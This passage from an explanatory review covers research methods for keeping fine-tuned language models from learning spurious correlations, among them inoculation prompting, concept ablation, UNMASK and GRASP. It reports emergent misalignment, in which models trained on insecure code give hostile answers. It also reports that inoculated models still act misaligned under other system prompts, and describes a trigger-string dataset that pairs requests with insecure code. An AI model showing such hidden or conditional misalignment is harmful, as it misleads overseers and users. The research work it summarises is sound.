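Each judge rated a free-text answer by imagining the prompt with the attribute swapped, without seeing the answer to the other prompt. A judge can catch a stereotype this way, but may miss that one group gets slightly less thorough advice. The judges gave identical ratings to 81% of the starting model's answers on invariant pairs, but nearly all of these ratings were high, and agreement beyond chance was only fair. Averaging over many answers reduces the noise, but it can't correct for differences that all the judges miss.

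### Who decides when the answers should match

In another experiment, Demir and colleagues trained on all kinds of prompt except the agnostic pairs, and applied their objectives only to the invariant pairs. The quality of answers to dependent pairs stayed close to the starting model's, whereas it fell under ordinary GRPO. However, the gap on DiscrimEval grew as much as it did without the objectives, and the model trained with Transformed Reward Expectation Matching did worse than the one trained with ordinary GRPO on questions that call for different treatment.

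The method uses the labels to determine where to enforce invariance, so the labelling policy is the causal knowledge of the task. The policy has to cover each request separately because no single claim about gender holds for all of them. People had to decide on the policy, although a language model can apply it to thousands of pairs.

Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels encode "contestable normative claims", and they plan to release the prompt pairs without the scoring rubrics. One of the invariant pairs asks how a white or a black person can reach a long-term savings goal. A model loses points if it suggests savings programmes run by black community organisations to the black user, yet the same policy allows answers to differ when the available resources differ. Another pair asks which Disneyland rides a ten-year-old boy or girl would enjoy. Gender may well help predict a child's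 favourite ride, so labelling that pair invariant is partly a decision about how to treat children.

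## Knowledge stated in plain language or proposed by a language model

Demir and colleagues needed a written policy to decide when race and gender should matter in a prompt. Other researchers have tried using only a one-sentence description of the unwanted feature, or no human description at all. If that works, a developer could avoid a spurious correlation without drawing a causal graph, recording an attribute for every text, or editing examples by hand.

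### Describing the unwanted feature

Two papers from October 2025, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, propose adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the prompt during training and leaving it out when the model is later used.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on restaurant reviews. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to score each review's sentiment from 0 to 4, using data filtered so that reviews mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. Tags in the prompt listed the concepts in each review, which made the shortcut easier to learn. The correlation was reversed in the test data. To inoculate the model, they instructed it in the training prompts to give higher scores to reviews about ambiance, without changing the reviews or their scores.

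The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Even the worst instruction did substantially better than ordinary training with a corrective instruction at test time. The method also outperformed the alternatives when the shortcut was a mention of food and the prompts had no tags.

Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size instead of ambiance, worked much less well. Wording could matter too. In an experiment on models that agree with users who are wrong, an instruction to "behave" as though the user's solution was right became far less effective when "behave" was changed to "respond". Wichers and colleagues found that wordings can be compared before training. The more an instruction made the untrained model rely on ambiance, the better it worked as an inoculation, with a correlation of 0.90. They also found no significant loss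 of task performance when they used inoculation on data without the unwanted behaviour, so inoculating against a correlation that isn't there seems to do little harm.

Naming a feature that the model needs could be a more serious mistake. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the prompts included "You always capitalize your responses", it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

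The training answers were identical in the two cases, and nothing in them marked either trait as unwanted. This is much like the tie in Lin and colleagues' theorem, and one sentence was enough to break it. But the sentence can break the tie in either direction, so a developer who inoculated a sentiment model against words of praise might weaken the skill the training was meant to teach.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Suppose a model answers English questions in Spanish 1% of the time without an instruction and 99% of the time when told to. The training loss for choosing Spanish, −log p, is about 4.6 without the instruction and 0.01 with it, so the instruction leaves the model almost nothing to learn about speaking Spanish.

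If this is right, the model must already understand the description. In another experiment, a model learned an invented association between a persona and a trait, such as "Alice" and capital letters. Instructions that relied on such an association worked only after that training.

The description doesn't have to be exact. In half of another dataset, the user's request contained a trigger string and the response was insecure code. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" prevented most of the harm without naming the string. One that mentioned only unusual behaviour was much less effective, so the developer still had to know what kind of feature to suspect.

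Inoculation may also hide a trait instead of preventing the model from learning it. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give hostile or harmful answers on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminates the effect in ordinary tests. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained this way still gave misaligned answers when given various other system prompts (standing instructions to the model), including a harmless one.

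Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. It changes a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. According to *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026), someone identifies a direction in the activations that corresponds to the unwanted concept, and training then proceeds with that direction removed.

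In one test, a model with 32 billion parameters learned to write insecure code, which was the intended task, and misaligned answers on other topics were the spurious side effect. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 4.0% misaligned answers, counting only coherent ones, and two versions of concept ablation reduced this to 0.5% and 2.4%. They also reduced the share of insecure code from 93.9% to 84.8% and 87.3%, respectively. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that ablation can hurt the task because the pretrained model may legitimately use the ablated direction. Like inoculation, concept ablation needs someone who can recognise the unwanted concept.

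### Asking a language model for the shortcuts

Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava's *UNMASK* presents a pipeline in which a language model proposes the suspicious features. For MultiNLI, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 sentence pairs in small batches, without their labels. The prompt defines the task and asks for patterns that are "not logically necessary for the classification". For each pattern, GPT-4o also writes a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair.
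2. The pipeline merges duplicates, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches each description. This reduces 625 proposals to 172.
3. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. The ten with the highest scores go forward.
4. The pipeline drops any pattern that doesn't lead the classifier to predict the associated label too often when that label is wrong. GPT-4o then edits examples to remove the remaining patterns without changing the correct label. Qwen3-32B labels each edited pair without seeing the intended answer, and the pipeline discards pairs where the two disagree.
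5. Each confirmed pattern, present or absent, is combined with each label to define groups for retraining.

Let y be the label associated with a pattern, x the original pair and x′ the edited one. The fourth step measures

Δp = P(y | x′) − P(y | x)

Both pairs have the same correct label, so this is an invariance test written by a language model. A pattern counts as exploited if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

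The ten patterns included three versions of word overlap, negation words in the hypothesis, and hypotheses much longer than their premises. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model appeared to use the pattern most strongly associated with its label, which was "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that models don't necessarily exploit strong correlations in the data.

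That is true in principle, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation words did (7.9 points). The tests differed mainly in size, with 421 edited examples for negation words and 27 for this pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that a test that small had only about a one in three chance of detecting the effect.

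The pipeline is certainly cheap. A full run on MultiNLI cost less than ten dollars in fees for the language models.

### What retraining achieved

Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns found in MultiNLI to raise BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, with little loss of accuracy on MultiNLI itself. They trained BERT alongside a small model whose only input was whether each pattern was present. They gave less weight to examples that the small model could already predict, so learning the patterns did less to lower BERT's training loss. They also gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. Retraining the last layer brought no improvement on natural language inference.

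Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so the improved BERT was still often wrong. On one of the three types of pairs without entailment, its accuracy rose only from 1% to 19%. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained four points.

On CivilComments, retraining the last layer did raise BERT's worst-group accuracy, from 59.0% to 71.84%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 70.1% with hand-labelled groups, but Ravuru and Srivastava didn't rerun that experiment, and their own three runs varied by about two points, so the methods are best regarded as equal. Six of the ten patterns contained identity terms, which together covered all eight of the dataset's identities except "male" and "female".

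A comparison with simple word counts suggests that most of the improvement did not depend on these identities. The ten words most strongly associated with a label were all insults. Groups based on them raised worst-group accuracy to 64.8%, though the runs varied widely. Putting candidates from the word counts through the pipeline's statistical tests raised it to 68.2%. Single words were therefore enough for more than two thirds of the gain, and GPT-4o's proposals added 3.65 points. This fits the earlier evidence that balancing the labels alone helps a lot on CivilComments.

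The method that had worked best on HANS, without the extra weights, scored 69.3% with the word counts and 66.0% with GPT-4o's patterns. For each of the eight identities, GPT-4o's patterns made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones than the simpler ways of finding features did. Garg and colleagues' penalty had also made a classifier miss more toxic comments.

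### Where the causal judgement came from

People defined each task and told GPT-4o to look for superficial, non-causal patterns, but they did not list the spurious features. GPT-4o had to find those using what it had learned from other text. That text may well have included research on MultiNLI, since the papers on negation and word overlap appeared years before GPT-4o, so its success in finding these two shortcuts is weak evidence that it could find shortcuts in an unfamiliar task.

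GPT-4o's judgement was also unreliable. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied the pipeline to film reviews, it proposed lists of words like "excellent" and "terrible", even though these words are relevant to sentiment. Ten lists for each of two datasets passed the statistical tests. If the pipeline had stopped there, it would have made the same mistake the competency rule made with "delicious".

The edits prevented this mistake. Thirteen of the lists had enough examples to test, and the test confirmed none of them as exploited. Removing the words changed the predicted probability by less than one percentage point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava rightly regard this as the correct result, but it doesn't show that BERT ignores "excellent". The edited review had to stay positive, so it had to keep some other praise that BERT could respond to. The test worked because GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B supplied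 the knowledge of what keeps a review positive. In a sample of 100 accepted edits from the other two tasks, a human reviewer found that 94 had kept the correct label.

On CivilComments, the pipeline classed insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" as spurious signs of toxicity. Removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 66.8 points, the largest effect of any pattern. Because an edit could remove several patterns at once, part of this effect may be due to another pattern. But an insult is evidence of toxicity in roughly the way "terrible" is evidence of a bad review. Many comments are toxic only because of an insult, and an editor who removed it would have to add some other abuse to keep the label the same. The test can therefore show that a classifier depends on insults, but not that this dependence is a mistake.

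The same problem affects negation. *UNMASK* treats negation words as logically independent of whether two sentences conflict, but Joshi and colleagues showed that removing "not" often removes the contradiction. An edit that removes "not" and preserves the label then has to express the contradiction another way. The pipeline can therefore detect that a model relies too much on negation words, but it doesn't show that those words are irrelevant to the label.

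Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery and statistical steps on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. They did not test a reward model, so these results describe the benchmark's data. In the table, an odds ratio of 6.4 means the odds of rejection are 6.4 times as high when the pattern is present.

| Type of prompt | Pattern | Associated with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
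| Focus | Answer longer than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | Refusal of a request involving personal information | Preferred | 161 |
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred | 2.8 |
| Ties | Names of Harry Potter houses | Preferred | 3.6 |

Section headings and a stock opening phrase are plausible shortcuts. But refusing to reveal personal information may be what made an answer better, and the house names could be correct answers to a question about Harry Potter. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the house names to annotation noise. The counts can't show which explanation is right, and the pipeline made no edits here that might have helped. For prompts that test precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests.

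### Surprise as a sign of spuriousness

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to find the unwanted feature without a description from a person or a language model. Their method, GRASP, uses the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. They start from a causal account in which the person who assembles a dataset is a confounder. For example, someone who asks for insecure code from a malicious programmer determines both the task and the malicious persona. They point to an earlier experiment in which the same insecure code, presented as teaching material, didn't cause emergent misalignment.

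The method relies on these assumptions:

- The incidental trait, such as a persona, pushes the weights in the same direction in every example.
- The task is varied, so its push is spread over many directions.
- The trait pushes much harder than the task, because the pretrained model didn't expect the two to go together. They call this "spurious means surprising".

Under these assumptions, they prove that the strongest direction in the weight change is close to the direction of the trait. Let s be the strength of the trait's push divided by that of the task, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. Apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows,

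match between the two directions ≥ 1 − 2 / (s√r)

where 1 is a perfect match. If s = 5 and r = 16, the match is at least 0.9. If s = 0.5, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

GRASP fine-tunes the model once, records the strongest direction for each set of weights and discards the result. It then fine-tunes again from the start. If u and v are the vectors that describe the recorded direction, each training gradient g becomes

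g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

This removes only the part of the update that lies along the recorded direction. Unlike in concept ablation, the model keeps what it learned along that direction in pretraining, but fine-tuning can't add to it.

In the insecure code experiment, GRASP eliminated misaligned answers and the model still wrote insecure code 92.3% of the time. A smaller model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 2.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.5% with GRASP.

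The remaining experiment used financial advice posts from Reddit, selected so that 70% leaned politically right. The measured probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions rose from 33.6% to 47.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and to 39.7% with GRASP. The financial content of the answers scored 0.99 out of 5 with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues present as an improvement. But the model had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning. Both versions had therefore become worse at the task, which makes this a poor test of whether GRASP preserves a useful skill.

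These results show that a method can find some unwanted traits without labels. However, the researchers chose datasets in which their assumptions plausibly hold, and they suggest that people inspect the directions and make a "domain-informed judgment" about whether to remove them. A strong, surprising direction could represent what the developer wants the model to learn. If a developer wanted the model in the Spanish experiment to learn capital letters, GRASP could not determine that Spanish was the trait to remove.

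GRASP is consistent with Lin and colleagues' theorem, because the pretrained model's expectations reflect a much larger body of text, which works rather like a second environment. The method therefore depends on what that text contains. If that text already associates a minority group with abuse, a new dataset that repeats the association will match the model's expectations, and GRASP may leave the association in place.

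The CivilComments results suggest that this risk is real. Before any retraining, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, lower than BERT's 59.0%, even though RoBERTa had stronger pretraining and did far better on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that stronger pretraining may be associated with a deeper reliance on identity in toxicity data. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, but they show that better pretraining doesn't reduce every shortcut.

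### Answers that stay the same across contexts

In *Against All Likelihood*, David Lopez-Paz (2026), who co-proposed invariant risk minimisation, suggests using prompts to look for invariance. In the proposed procedure, a language model lists perspectives or irrelevant factors that might change the answer to a question. It answers the question in each of these contexts, then extracts what the answers have in common. Given a patient's symptoms, for example, it might answer as a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers have nothing in common, it should decline to answer. Developers could also fine-tune the model on the shared answers.

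The proposal is a sketch without experiments. Lopez-Paz hopes that it will succeed where invariant risk minimisation struggled, because a language model can write out its reasoning. A classifier outputs only a label such as "waterbird", while a language model might also write that it doesn't recognise the bird but can see water. This would reveal the shortcut if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

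Choosing the contexts still requires knowledge of the task. To propose the right changes, a model has to distinguish a good test of a sentiment judgement, such as changing an actor's name, from a bad one, such as removing "not". Lopez-Paz accepts that nobody can specify the admissible contexts in advance, and that too many contexts could leave an answer with no content. He suggests that the model could revise its list of contexts in light of its answers, much as scientists revise their ideas about which conditions matter.

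He also warns that contexts generated by a single model aren't independent sources. If the pretraining text repeated often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, the model might give that answer whether it was writing as a teacher or as a journalist. Correcting such an error requires other models, documents or experiments.

Lopez-Paz quotes a remark by Judea Pearl that helps explain why these methods work. Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, had proved that observational data alone can't answer causal questions. He reconsidered how this applies to language models, because their training text can itself contain causal information that they can repeat. For example, people have written a great deal about films and how reviews work, so a model can learn from text that an actor's name doesn't make a review positive.

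Pretraining text is much less likely to cover how a particular dataset came about. In the hospital example, a language model could propose that the style of a note shouldn't affect the diagnosis. But its pretraining text wouldn't include the fact that the hospital sends patients with heart conditions to one caregiver, or which patient records would account for that choice, unless someone at the hospital had written this down.
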